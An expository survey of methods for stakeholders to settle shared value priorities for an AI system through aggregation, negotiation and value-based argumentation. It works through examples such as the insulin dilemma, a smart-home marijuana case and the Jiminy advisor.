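# Negotiation and argumentation as ways for a group to agree on values before an AI acts on them

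## What it means for a group to agree on values before an AI acts

AI systems increasingly act for several people at once, such as the members of a household, the staff and patients of a hospital, or the residents of a town. These people, the system's *stakeholders*, tend to share many values, such as safety, privacy and fairness, but disagree about which should take priority when two conflict. A system that serves them all needs a common set of priorities. One proposal is for the stakeholders, or programs representing them, to negotiate or argue until they agree on those priorities, which the system then follows.

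Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, give a domestic example. A home assistant has information that someone in the house secretly smoked a cigarette. That person's partner is talking to the assistant, which can disclose this or withhold it. The smoker's privacy counts against disclosure, while the partner's autonomy counts in favour, because people make better choices when they know what is going on around them. Both people may well care about privacy and autonomy in general, but the assistant needs a ranking of the two for this kind of case before the conversation starts.

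### Values, interpretations and norms

A *value* is something a person considers important when judging actions. A *value system* is a person's or group's values, the importance they give to each, and their view of what each requires. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) represents a value system with four parts: a set of values, a set of alternatives to choose between, a weight for each value (the weights add up to 1), and a table that rates every alternative on every value. The ratings are the person's *interpretations*, meaning how well the person thinks each alternative serves each value.

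In their example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. The friends agree to consider power (control over where one goes and when), tradition and safety, and they rate each option from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The last two columns below combine the ratings in the simplest way, by multiplying each one by its weight and adding up the results.

| | Weights (power, tradition, safety) | Ratings of private car | Ratings of car sharing | Private car, total | Car sharing, total |
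|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Friend 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Friend 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Friend 4 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

People can disagree over how much a value matters, as friends 1 and 2 do about safety (0.2 against 0.6), or over what a value requires. Friends 1 and 4 are the extreme case of the second kind. Their weights are not very far apart, but friend 1 thinks the private car is best on every count and friend 4 thinks it is worst on every count. If friend 4 adopted all of friend 1's weights, his totals would not change. Getting a group to agree on how to rank its values can therefore achieve nothing if its members disagree about what those values require.

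People who share a value can still disagree about what it requires. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes two people who both appeal to the good of the community when they argue about a polluting factory. One defends the factory because it brings jobs, and the other opposes it because the pollution does harm. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) gives a case from practice, uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. For a group of single mothers, fairness meant that nobody should keep asking for help without offering any. A group supporting older people also wanted fairness, but the older people mostly ask for help and don't volunteer, so for this group it had to mean splitting the work evenly among the volunteers.

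Such differences matter because an AI system acts on *norms*, rules for what should or may be done in given circumstances, rather than on the word "fairness", and small differences of interpretation lead to quite different norms. Osman and d'Inverno imagine uHelp comparing a member's requests with the number of times that member has helped someone. Members who volunteer but are never picked would then lose the right to ask for help. Counting offers of help instead fixes this. Both versions are readings of "balanced give and take", so a group that had agreed only on that phrase would not yet have agreed on how the app should treat volunteers who are never picked.

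### Where the proposal comes from

In *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, Osman and d'Inverno (2023) set out four research challenges for systems in which people and programs interact. One of them, the "value aggregation and agreement problem", is how to get from the values of individuals to the values of a collective. Aggregation means computing the group's value system from what its members report. Agreement means giving the members tools, such as argumentation and negotiation, to work out for themselves what their values mean and how much each one matters. In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) again presents argumentation and negotiation as the alternative to aggregation.

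These papers state a problem and suggest a kind of solution, but they don't supply a procedure. The 2024 framework leaves it to future work to explain how a collective reaches agreement, and its worked example uses aggregation instead. It also leaves open who gets a say. A robot's manufacturer might set the robot's values, a hospital might leave the choice to an elected board of medics, and an app's users might vote.

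Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue more strongly for negotiation. Their example is an environmental monitoring drone that has to balance good data against the privacy of people living nearby and the disturbance of wildlife. Aviation law and safety rules are not negotiable. Within those limits, the acceptable amount of disturbance may depend on the season or the mood of the community, so one agreement made before launch will not last the life of the machine. Agreeing "before an AI acts" therefore has to mean agreeing before it acts in a given kind of situation, with the option of reopening the agreement. Autili and colleagues also observe that existing software for automated negotiation deals mainly with prices and resources. It assumes that the parties' preferences are well defined and can be measured against each other,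 and neither assumption is safe for values.

### Three routes to a shared answer

**Aggregation** applies a fixed rule to the members' stated views. If the four friends average their weights, the group's value system puts safety first (0.375), then power (0.35), then tradition (0.275). If they also average their ratings, car sharing scores about 4.3 and the private car about 3.5, so car sharing wins. This method is quick and works as well for four million people as for four. But on power, the average rating of both options is exactly 4, the middle of the scale, even though the friends rated the private car 7, 6, 2 and 1, and none of them gave it a 4. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) warn of a consensus like this that represents no individual.

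The choice of rule also affects how much a member can gain by lying. Liscio and colleagues distinguish a utilitarian consensus, which stays close to the majority, from an egalitarian one, which minimises the distance to the most distant member. For the weight on safety alone, the friends report 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. Any figure between 0.3 and 0.4 minimises the total distance to the four of them, and 0.4 minimises the largest distance. If friend 2 claims 0.9 when he really thinks 0.6, the utilitarian answer does not change, but the egalitarian answer rises to 0.55, close to what he wanted. The egalitarian rule therefore protects outliers but also gives people a reason to pretend to be one. Liscio and colleagues note that a single misreport can shift an egalitarian result significantly.

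**Negotiation** means exchanging offers and concessions until the parties accept one outcome, without anyone having to change their mind. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if the talks fail, and it strongly affects which outcomes they will accept. Suppose (this is an addition to the original example) that without a deal there is no trip, and that each friend rates staying at home at 2. Then friend 4 will refuse the private car, which is worth 1 to him, and friend 1 will refuse car sharing for the same reason, so the option that won under aggregation cannot get everyone's consent. The friends could instead agree to take the private car on the way out and a shared car on the way back. If both legs count equally, this compromise is worth 4.0, 4.0, 3.7 and 4.0 to the four friends, so they all prefer it to staying at home.

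An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Staying at home fails this test because the compromise is better for all four friends. The compromise passes, but so does car sharing in both directions, which leaves friend 1 with the lowest possible score. Pareto efficiency rules out waste but has no bearing on fairness. All four friends would accept any split in which the shared car covers between one sixth and five sixths of the journey. *Bargaining solutions* are formulas for picking one point in such a range. The range depends on the disagreement point. If friend 1 could drive there alone and rated that at 5, he would accept a shared car for at most a third of the way, and so would get better terms without having offered anyone a better reason.

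Negotiation has one technical advantage over averaging. Each friend compares only his own numbers, so nobody has to decide whether one person's 4 equals another's. But negotiation takes effort, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that it scales poorly and often fails in large or very divided populations. They make this claim to motivate their own, different method and do not test it, but it is plausible because any member can refuse to agree.

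**Argumentation** means exchanging reasons and objections, and accepting the conclusions that survive. Friend 2 rated the private car only 3 for safety because he considers himself a bad driver. Someone can reply that friend 1 could drive. If friend 2 finds that convincing and raises his rating to 5, his total for the private car goes from 3.6 to 4.8. He then prefers it to car sharing, which he gives 4.4, even though his weights haven't changed. The argument changes an interpretation that rested on a factual assumption, that he would be driving. It is much less obvious what argument would change the weight of 0.6 he gives to safety.

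Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use a program to construct and weigh the arguments. They start from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an action is permissible if it follows from principles nobody could reasonably reject. In the cigarette example, the program stores a number for how strongly disclosure bears on each value for each person, and it ignores any concern below 2. The smoker's concern for privacy is 3. One rule lets the owner of a piece of information object to sharing it with somebody else, which yields "do not disclose". Another rule lets the partner argue for disclosure on grounds of autonomy, with a strength of 2. The smoker's objection is stronger, so the conclusion remains "do not disclose". The program never adds strengths across people or values, so many people with weak objections cannot override one person with a strong one.

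The program constructs a hypothetical negotiation between the smoker and the partner, who never speak to each other. In practice, the system's designers would usually set the numbers or infer them from context. If people set their own numbers, they can cheat. For example, a partner who claimed 4 for autonomy would win. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Moving from averages to arguments has not removed the problem of good faith seen in friend 2's inflated 0.9.

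### What each kind of talk is trying to achieve

In 1995 the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted conversations into six types by their starting point and purpose. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces the scheme. Inquiry, information-seeking and eristic dialogue (roughly, quarrelling) matter less here. A group might use the other three types to settle its values.

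| Type | Starts from | Goal of the dialogue | Aim of each participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | Persuade the others |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best out of it for oneself |
| Deliberation | A need for action | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome |

Participants also commit to different things in each kind of dialogue. In persuasion, they accept that something is true. In negotiation, they concede some good or service in the hope of a similar concession, without admitting that the other side was right. So the friends' half-and-half journey is a successful negotiation even though neither persuaded the other. Deliberation aims at agreement but can end without it, because someone in authority may make the decision. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton (2013)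 argue in *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* that persuading someone to act looks like deliberating with them, but that the participants' different aims affect whether they can reach a successful outcome.

Shifting from one type of dialogue to another can cause trouble, though some shifts help. Walton and Macagno discuss a contractor who wants to lay a house's foundations two feet deep when the owner thinks five is usual. The contractor says the owner should give way this time because he himself gave way on the steel girders in the roof. The owner declines to trade and asks about building standards, soil and earthquake risk. This shift helps because it replaces a deadlock over concessions with a question that has an answer. In another of their examples, a wife offers to cook if her husband washes the dishes, and he replies "Why should I?", as if she had made a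 claim she had to prove. Groups discussing values both make offers and argue for claims, and it isn't always clear from a transcript which they are doing. The six types are normative models, as Walton stresses elsewhere, and real conversations mix them.

### Four things "stable" can mean

People call an agreement stable for at least four different reasons, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The question for each system and experiment below is therefore which of the four it shows.

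The least demanding sense of agreement is that the process ends. Participants stop making offers, or an algorithm reaches a point after which nothing changes. One can often prove on paper that this will happen, but everyone may still hate the result.

An agreement may also be stable, meaning that no party or coalition of parties gains by leaving it. The half-and-half journey is stable against any one friend leaving, since each prefers it to staying at home. It isn't stable against groups leaving, because friends 2, 3 and 4 could do better by leaving friend 1 behind and sharing a car in both directions, which would give them 4.4, 5.3 and 7.0. Osman and d'Inverno expect something similar when a collective's values clash badly enough with a member's own, with the member quitting to look for a better match. They add that some members have no choice but to stay. Someone who shares a home with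 an assistant can't easily opt out of it, and if people stay in an agreement only because they can't leave, their staying is little evidence that they consent.

An agreement can also be stable against argument, meaning that new reasons do not overturn it. The partner's appeal to autonomy did not change the verdict on the cigarette, but the smoker's consent would, because under the program's rules consent cancels the privacy objection and the case for disclosure then succeeds. Similarly, the friends began three to one in favour of car sharing, but one remark about who would drive left them split two to two.

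Lastly, the parties may still hold to the agreement months later. Tzeng and Dignum think that people commonly accept compromises in the short term and drift back to their own values over longer periods, like an employee who values transparency but agrees to keep something from a client while negotiations last. They assume this and give no data for it. If they are right, negotiated agreements should be especially prone to this drift, because a party to a deal has given something up without being persuaded. Whether an agreement has lasted can't be proved from the procedure that produced it, so someone has to ask the parties again later.

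## Value-based argumentation: arguments ranked by the values they serve

A group that will accept whatever conclusions survive its arguments needs an exact definition of "survive". The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave the standard one in 1995. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), Bench-Capon extended it to people who rank their values differently and showed that they can sometimes still all accept the same conclusion.

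### Arguments and attacks

An *argumentation framework*, in Dung's sense, consists of a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. It does not include the content of the arguments.

Bench-Capon's main example is a puzzle about two diabetics, Hal and Carla. Hal has lost his insulin in an accident and will soon fall into a coma. He enters Carla's house while she is out and uses some of hers. Here is a simplified version with four arguments. (The values in the third column come in later.)

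| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A diabetic may take another person's insulin to survive | Life | – |
| B | Taking it infringes her property | Property | A |
| C | He will replace it | Property | B |
| D | The poor should not have to pay for survival | Life | C |

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if none of its members attacks another. It is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends itself, meaning that whenever an argument attacks a member, some member attacks that argument. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that isn't part of any larger admissible set. It represents a position that someone could consistently hold.

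In the insulin case, nothing attacks D, so D is in. D attacks C, so C is out. B then has no surviving attacker, so B is in and A is out. The only preferred extension is {B, D}, so Hal is not allowed to take the insulin.

Other frameworks do not settle which arguments to accept. If there are only two arguments and they attack each other, each forms a preferred extension by itself, and Dung's definitions give no reason to choose between them. If three arguments attack one another in a ring, the only preferred extension is the empty set. Moral disputes often look like this. Bench-Capon imagines two people arguing about income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other wants to reward enterprise. Neither will withdraw, even though each can grant that the other has a point, because they disagree about which point matters more.

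### Adding values

Bench-Capon assigns each argument the value that accepting it would promote or defend. An *audience* is an ordering of the values. The idea goes back to the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that arguments get their force from the values of the people they address. An attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's. Otherwise it succeeds, including when both arguments serve the same value. Each audience removes the failed attacks and applies Dung's definitions to what remains.

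If someone puts life first, B's attack on A now fails. D still defeats C, which leaves B undefeated, so this person accepts {A, B, D}. Hal may take the insulin even though it infringes Carla's property, and his poverty excuses him from replacing it.

For someone who puts property first, D's attack on C fails, so C defeats B, the only argument that attacks A. This person accepts {A, C, D} and concludes that Hal may take the insulin because he will replace it.

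Both accept A, so they agree on the act without agreeing on values. They still disagree about what Hal owes Carla afterwards. If the discussion had stopped after A and B, they would have disagreed about the act too, since B defeats A for anyone who puts property first. They agree on the act because C, which is also an argument about property, counters B.

Ranking values also resolves many of the deadlocks in Dung's original scheme. In a ring of attacks that involves two or more values, at least one argument must attack another whose value ranks higher. That attack fails, which settles the rest of the ring. Bench-Capon shows that if no ring consists entirely of arguments for the same value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty. It is easy to find by accepting every argument that nothing defeats, discarding the arguments those defeat, and repeating.

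### What every audience accepts

An argument is *objectively acceptable* if it belongs to the preferred extension under every ordering of the values, *subjectively acceptable* if it belongs under only some orderings, and *indefensible* if it belongs under none. In the simplified insulin case, A and D are objectively acceptable, while B and C are subjectively acceptable. A system serving both people could therefore act on A without settling whether life or property comes first.

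The word "objectively" overstates the guarantee, which covers only people who rank the values. Everyone who ranks life and property accepts A, whichever they put first. Someone who puts neither above the other has no grounds for ignoring any attack, so they reach Dung's original result, accepting {B, D} and rejecting A.

The guarantee also covers only the arguments that people have raised so far. Bench-Capon's own version has six arguments, one of which is that taking the insulin endangers Carla's life. That argument attacks the claim that Hal may save himself, and because both serve life, no ranking of values can block the attack. Both audiences now reject the claim and accept that Hal must compensate Carla. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before she needs it. He then supposes that Carla is a pharmacist and not a diabetic, which removes the danger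 to her, and the two audiences disagree. When he adds that other diabetics may depend on her stock and that Hal can't know how much she has, both audiences again agree that Hal must compensate her.

Nobody's values changed in this sequence. Objective acceptance survives a change in priorities, but a new argument can overturn it. Bench-Capon advises people who dislike a result to attack it with an argument that serves the same value. In a dispute over two values, this can turn a conclusion that every audience accepts into one that no audience accepts.

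### A dialogue between two agents

So far everyone has known all the arguments. Black and Atkinson's *Agreeing what to do* studies two software agents that share a goal but start with different arguments and rank the values differently. Each argument has the form "this action achieves the goal and promotes (or demotes) this value". An agent finds an action *agreeable* if, given its own arguments and those it has heard from the other agent, at least one argument for the action survives under its own ranking.

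The agents take turns. Each makes the first of these moves that is open to it:

1. Agree to an action that the other has proposed, if it is agreeable.
2. Propose an agreeable action and give one argument for it.
3. Give an argument against a proposed action that it does not find agreeable.
4. Offer to close the dialogue.

The dialogue succeeds when both agree to the same action in consecutive turns, and fails when both offer to close.

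In Black and Atkinson's example, two agents want to have dinner together. The first cares most about distance and the second about cost. The second proposes a Chinese restaurant because it is cheap. The first doesn't find this agreeable. It has wanted to go to an Italian restaurant all along because the restaurant is nearby, so it proposes that one and adds that it is cheap too. The second didn't know that and agrees. Neither agent learned the other's full ordering of values, and they didn't have to settle on a shared one.

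Black and Atkinson prove that every such dialogue ends, that any action the agents agree on is agreeable to both, and that the dialogue succeeds if some action is agreeable to both when it ends. The second result holds because the rules let an agent agree only to actions it finds agreeable. It therefore depends on the agents following the rules, and Black and Atkinson assume that they cooperate and do not mislead each other. It also covers only what the agents find agreeable given what they know when the dialogue ends.

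A dialogue can fail even when the agents have the arguments they need to agree. In another example, each agent has an argument for the same action, based on the value that the other ranks highest. But the second agent happens to open with a different argument for the action, which doesn't persuade the first. The first replies with an objection, which changes the second agent's mind. Both then close the dialogue without having stated the argument that would have convinced the other. Black and Atkinson suggest that agents could learn from the dialogue which values the other cares about and choose their arguments accordingly.

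Sometimes no choice of arguments can lead to agreement. If each agent has one argument for its own preferred action, and ranks the value its argument serves above the value the other's serves, neither will ever find the other's proposal agreeable. For such cases, Black and Atkinson propose a further dialogue in which the agents would negotiate over the values themselves by trading changes in their orderings. For instance, each might move its second value into first place. Black and Atkinson leave the design of this dialogue to future work.

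### The dialogue in simulation

Black and Bentley (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, ran this kind of dialogue about 1.8 million times with randomly generated arguments. They varied the number of values and the number of actions from 2 to 10, and the number of arguments from 2 up to the maximum. With ten values and ten actions the maximum is 200, because each value can count for or against each action. The two agents each received half the arguments and a random ordering of the values. Black and Bentley ran each combination of settings 1,000 times.

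The baseline for the dialogue was "simple consensus forming", in which each agent lists the actions it finds agreeable before hearing from the other, and any action on both lists counts as a consensus. This method failed more than half the time, while up to 90% of dialogues succeeded, depending on the settings. Whenever simple consensus forming succeeded, the dialogue did too.

Black and Bentley also scored each outcome by whether the two agents would still find it agreeable if they knew all the arguments. An outcome got 3 points if both would, 2 if only one would, 1 if neither would, and 0 if the agents failed to agree. Consensus forming scored higher than the dialogue in fewer than 3% of runs. But with only two possible actions, the two methods tied more often than the dialogue won, so the dialogue's extra computation may not be worth it for a yes-or-no decision.

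The baseline is weak because it allows no exchange of information, and when it produced several actions, Black and Bentley scored the worst one. They did not compare the dialogue with voting rules. They also doubt whether their random scenarios resemble real disputes, where arguments for and against may not be equally common and one party may know much more than the other. The simulation covered only pairs of software agents.

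When the scenario contained more than about 80% of all possible arguments (95% if there were only two values), an agreement reached by either method was likely to be one that neither agent would have accepted with full information. Such an agreement may not last if the agents later learn of arguments they hadn't heard. In the extreme case, where the scenario contains every possible argument, every action has an objection based on each agent's highest value, and nothing in this system can defeat such an objection. The agents can then agree only if some of these objections go unmentioned.

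### Merging several audiences

If no conclusion is acceptable to every audience, a group that needs one answer must combine its members' views. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) compares two ways to do this. The group can merge its members' orderings of the values and use the result to decide which attacks succeed. Or it can merge their judgements of the attacks directly, for example by keeping every attack that at least half the members regard as successful.

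In one example, a panel of three experts considers a ban on diesel cars. The argument for the ban is based on environmental responsibility. An argument against it, based on social fairness, is that artisans can't afford new cars. A proposal to subsidise electric cars for artisans answers this objection, but an argument based on economic viability attacks the subsidy because there is no money for it. The panel combines the experts' rankings of these values using the Borda rule, under which each expert gives a value one point for every value they rank below it.

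| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic viability | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Social fairness | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Environmental responsibility | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Infrastructure efficiency | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Economic viability ranks highest, so the argument about money defeats the subsidy. The artisans' objection then stands, and it defeats the ban because social fairness outranks environmental responsibility.

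Now suppose that expert 2 swaps her bottom two values and puts infrastructure efficiency above social fairness. No argument about one of these values attacks an argument about the other, so the swap doesn't change how she judges any attack. But it lowers social fairness to 4 points, which ties it with environmental responsibility. If the panel breaks ties in favour of the environment, as Lisowski and colleagues have it do in this variation, the swap makes the artisans' objection fail and the ban survives.

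Merging the attacks directly avoids this problem but can produce a verdict that no ordering of the values would justify. Suppose three arguments, each serving a different value, attack one another in a ring. Each of three members thinks that only one attack succeeds, and each picks a different one. Two of the three members reject each attack, so the majority rejects them all. But all three attacks could fail only if each value ranked above the one before it all the way round the ring, which is impossible in any ordering.

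Lisowski and colleagues build on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to show that this problem isn't limited to majority rule. If a method of merging attacks always gives results that fit some ordering of the values, then it either doesn't judge each attack separately, sometimes drops an attack that all members support, or copies one member's view. They also describe a hybrid method, which finds an ordering that could explain each member's judgements and then merges those orderings. However, several orderings can usually explain the same judgements, and the choice between them can change the result, as it did for the diesel ban.

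Argument can reduce the number of questions a group disagrees on. The group must still choose an aggregation rule for the rest, and these rules have the same defects as they do in voting.

### Partial agreement and new arguments

A group may not need to agree on everything. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025), named after a management slogan for going along with a decision despite doubts, presents ways to measure how far a group agrees. One measure compares two positions by the share of arguments that both accept or both reject. In the simplified insulin case, the life-first and property-first positions match on two of the four arguments, A and D, so their similarity is 1/2.

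For a whole group, Kampik and Nieves look for the compromise position that suits its members best. One way is to choose the compromise that is most similar to the position of whichever member it satisfies least. That similarity is the *degree of minimal agreement*. Accepting A and D while rejecting B and C matches each person on three arguments out of four, so the degree is 3/4. Using the mean or median similarity instead makes the measure less sensitive to one person who disagrees with everyone else. The result also depends on which arguments the group counts, so if it only needs to settle A, agreement is already complete.

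They then consider what happens when people add arguments without withdrawing old ones or changing how the old ones attack one another. If no new argument attacks anything in a preferred extension, that set can still defend itself, and whoever held it can go on holding it. Complete agreement therefore survives as long as no new argument attacks anything that a member's position rests on. When people agree for different reasons, losing either person's reason is enough to end the agreement. In the insulin case, the person who puts property first relies on C to accept A. If someone points out that Hal has no means of replacing the insulin, C is defeated, because Bench-Capon lets factual arguments defeat any argument, whatever its value. B is then no longer defeated, so the property-first person rejects A, while the life-first person still accepts it.

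In one of Kampik and Nieves's examples, three agents that use different standards of acceptance begin in complete agreement about three arguments. Adding two self-contradictory arguments reduces their minimal agreement from 1 to 1/3. If the agents commit in advance to keep their earlier conclusions unless a new attack meets a strict test, minimal agreement stays at 1. However, some agents then keep conclusions that their own standards would have made them drop, more because they committed to them than because they are convinced.

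Kampik and Nieves also give numerical lower bounds on minimal agreement. These rest on the claim that it can never be lower than 1/2 when the number of arguments in question is even, and only slightly lower when it is odd. This claim doesn't hold for larger groups. For example, with two arguments and four people, one person might accept both arguments, one might accept neither, and the other two might each accept a different one. Every possible compromise is then the exact opposite of somebody's position, so minimal agreement is 0. Their qualitative point is that the fewer arguments everybody accepts to begin with, the less agreement one can guarantee, and this does not depend on the claim.

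### Who supplies the arguments and the labels

All these methods begin after someone has written down the arguments, decided which attack which, and given each one a value. Those choices can determine the outcome. The table lists argument C, that Hal will replace the insulin, under property, but replacing the insulin also protects Carla's life. If C is listed under life instead, D's attack on it succeeds for everybody. The property-first person then has no argument that defeats B and rejects A, so the two people no longer agree on A, even though their values and arguments have not changed.

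Lisowski and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the arguments and on the values behind them, which they acknowledge is "restrictive". Black and Atkinson partly relax this assumption by letting agents bring their own arguments, but they still assume that the agents have already settled the facts and the relevant values. Labels also wouldn't capture disagreements over interpretation, like the one between the uHelp groups about fairness.

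An ordering is also a crude way to describe what people care about. If life ranks above property, no argument based on property can defeat an argument about a tiny risk to life, however large the loss of property. Weights and ratings let the four friends choosing a car accept a small loss on one value for a large gain on another, which Bench-Capon's audiences can't do.

There is little experience with real disputes that might show how much these problems matter. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, examined 57 papers and found that many use the word "value" without defining it. They call for realistic dilemmas and data for comparing methods. The most common limitation in the papers was the amount of computation required. Checking one audience's ordering of values is quick, but ten values have more than 3.6 million possible orderings. Morgan and Wyner report that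 deciding whether any ordering makes an argument acceptable is NP-hard even for tightly restricted frameworks, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

The approach still has some use despite this objection, because a group that writes out its arguments can at least see whether it disagrees about a fact, a label or a priority. Only a disagreement about priority calls for ranking values. But whoever prepares the framework has considerable power over the result, and members may hide arguments to gain an advantage. The Jiminy advisor builds its arguments from rules that the stakeholders supply, which gives them a larger part in preparing the framework.

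## The Jiminy advisor: stakeholders' rules argued out inside a machine

The Jiminy advisor is a design for a software component that advises an autonomous machine, such as a smart home, when the parties affected by the machine's behaviour disagree about what it should do. It is named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) described the first version, and *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) substantially revised it. In both versions, each stakeholder supplies rules in advance. When needed, the component builds arguments from these rules, works out which ones withstand the counterarguments, and passes the result to the machine.

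### The teenager and the smart home

In the 2019 example, a family home with internal cameras and air-quality sensors detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can alert the parents, alert both the parents and the police, or do nothing. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system.

| | Argument | Source | Values | Attacks |
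|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | This is bad behaviour, so the house should tell the parents, and once they know, it should not call the police | Parents | Health, responsibility, autonomy | B |
| B | This is illegal behaviour, so the house should call the police | Law | Health, legality | A, C |
| C | The company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it | Manufacturer | Good to consumers, privacy | B |
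| D | If the smoking is medical, it does not count as illegal | Teenager | – | B |
| E | The smoking is recreational, going by what the house has observed | Sensors | – | D |

E defeats D, so the teenager's only argument fails. A and C each attack B, and B attacks them back. This leaves two preferred extensions, {B, E} and {A, C, E}. The house calls the police under the first and doesn't under the second.

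To choose between them, Liao and colleagues assume a ranking of the values, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. They then apply a "democratic" principle, under which one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second set, the first contains one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks every value in the other set, so the house calls the police.

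When the values form a single ranking like this, the principle amounts to comparing the top value on each side. It doesn't matter that two stakeholders oppose calling the police and only one supports it, or that five values count against it and two in favour. If responsibility ranked above legality, the house would not call the police. Liao and colleagues also consider an "elitist" principle, which in effect compares the lowest value on each side. Health is the lowest on both sides, so the result is a tie.

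The decision therefore depends on who ranks the values. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to do it when they approve a product, though users might do it for systems that can't cause much harm. They call the ranking an open problem and suggest that settling it may take another layer of argument. They also worry that a stakeholder who writes its rules after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

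### The three steps of the 2023 version

The 2023 version drops the ranking of values and has no fixed ranking of stakeholders, because the stakeholders may not agree on either. Instead it distinguishes three kinds of rule. *Regulative norms* impose obligations. *Constitutive norms* classify things, for example by stating that a certain remark counts as blasphemy. *Permissive norms* make exceptions, so an argument for a permission defeats an argument for the obligation it contradicts. With constitutive norms, stakeholders can disagree about what a situation is as well as what to do, which they could not when each argument was labelled with a value.

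The new example is a smart speaker that has picked up information about a grave danger to the public. The stakeholders supply these rules:

- **Law:** The device must comply with the law. Companies doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation.
- **Household:** A device that collects data should protect its users' privacy. A device that finds a grave threat should report it.
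- **Manufacturer:** A device that finds a grave threat should collect data without asking users' permission. Being registered in Norway, as the manufacturer is, counts as doing business there.

All the stakeholders share a list of which requirements conflict. On this list, protecting privacy conflicts with reporting the threat, with collecting data without permission and, oddly, with complying with the law.

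Jiminy first evaluates each stakeholder separately. The household's two rules conflict, and privacy wins because the list lets it attack reporting but not the reverse. This leaves the household with privacy, the law with legal compliance and the manufacturer with collecting data without permission, and each conflicts with the other two. Liao and colleagues call this a *moral dilemma*, meaning that the surviving obligations can't all be met. Jiminy then has three ways to resolve it.

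| Step | What changes | Positions that survive in the speaker example |
|---|---|---|
| Put the stakeholders' arguments together | Adds attacks | Protect privacy; *or* collect data without permission and report the threat |
| Pool their rules | Adds arguments | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report; *or* collect and report; *or* comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
| Apply precedence rules | Revises attacks | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report |

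(The article's abstract lists adding arguments before adding attacks, but its definitions follow the order given here.)

In the first step, each argument still comes from a single stakeholder, but it can now defeat another stakeholder's argument. This sometimes leaves only one course of action, but here it leaves two, and neither includes complying with the law.

In the second step, one argument can use rules from several stakeholders. The law's GDPR rule applies only to companies doing business in Norway, and one of the manufacturer's rules classifies it as such a company. Together, these rules produce an argument for complying with the GDPR that neither stakeholder could have built alone. In this example, the new argument brings back the conflict between privacy and legal compliance that the first step had removed.

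Liao and colleagues also give a variant in which pooling the rules works. They replace the law's GDPR rule with one that permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. Combined with the manufacturer's classification, this permission defeats both the household's argument for privacy and the manufacturer's argument for collecting data. The speaker should then comply with the law and report the threat.

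The third step uses rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in which circumstances. The example has three: the law takes precedence over the manufacturer when a device collects data, the law takes precedence over the household when there is a grave threat, and the household takes precedence over the law when there is no such threat. These rules cancel the other parties' attacks on the law's arguments and let the argument for legal compliance defeat the one for collecting data without permission, so only one position survives.

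Combining the smart home's arguments would produce the same deadlock over the police as in 2019. If pooling the rules didn't break the deadlock, the house would need a rule for when the law or the family takes precedence. A rule favouring the law whenever there is a crime would bring in the police, while one favouring the family when nobody is in danger would leave the matter to the parents.

### Whether the result is an agreement

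Jiminy finds a "moral agreement" when the surviving obligations don't conflict, whether or not the stakeholders accept the outcome. The household asked the speaker to protect privacy, but the speaker won't, and nobody asks the household whether it accepts this. The process is closer to arbitration on written submissions than to negotiation or persuasion in the ordinary sense, because nobody has made a concession or changed their mind.

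The 2023 article suggests that, for sensitive applications, stakeholders could consent to arbitration by agreeing beforehand to accept the recommendation from the earliest stage at which no dilemma remains. They would then have agreed on a procedure, though not on values. But the design doesn't require this consent, and Liao and colleagues take the precedence rules as given, adding only that where the rules come from depends on the domain.

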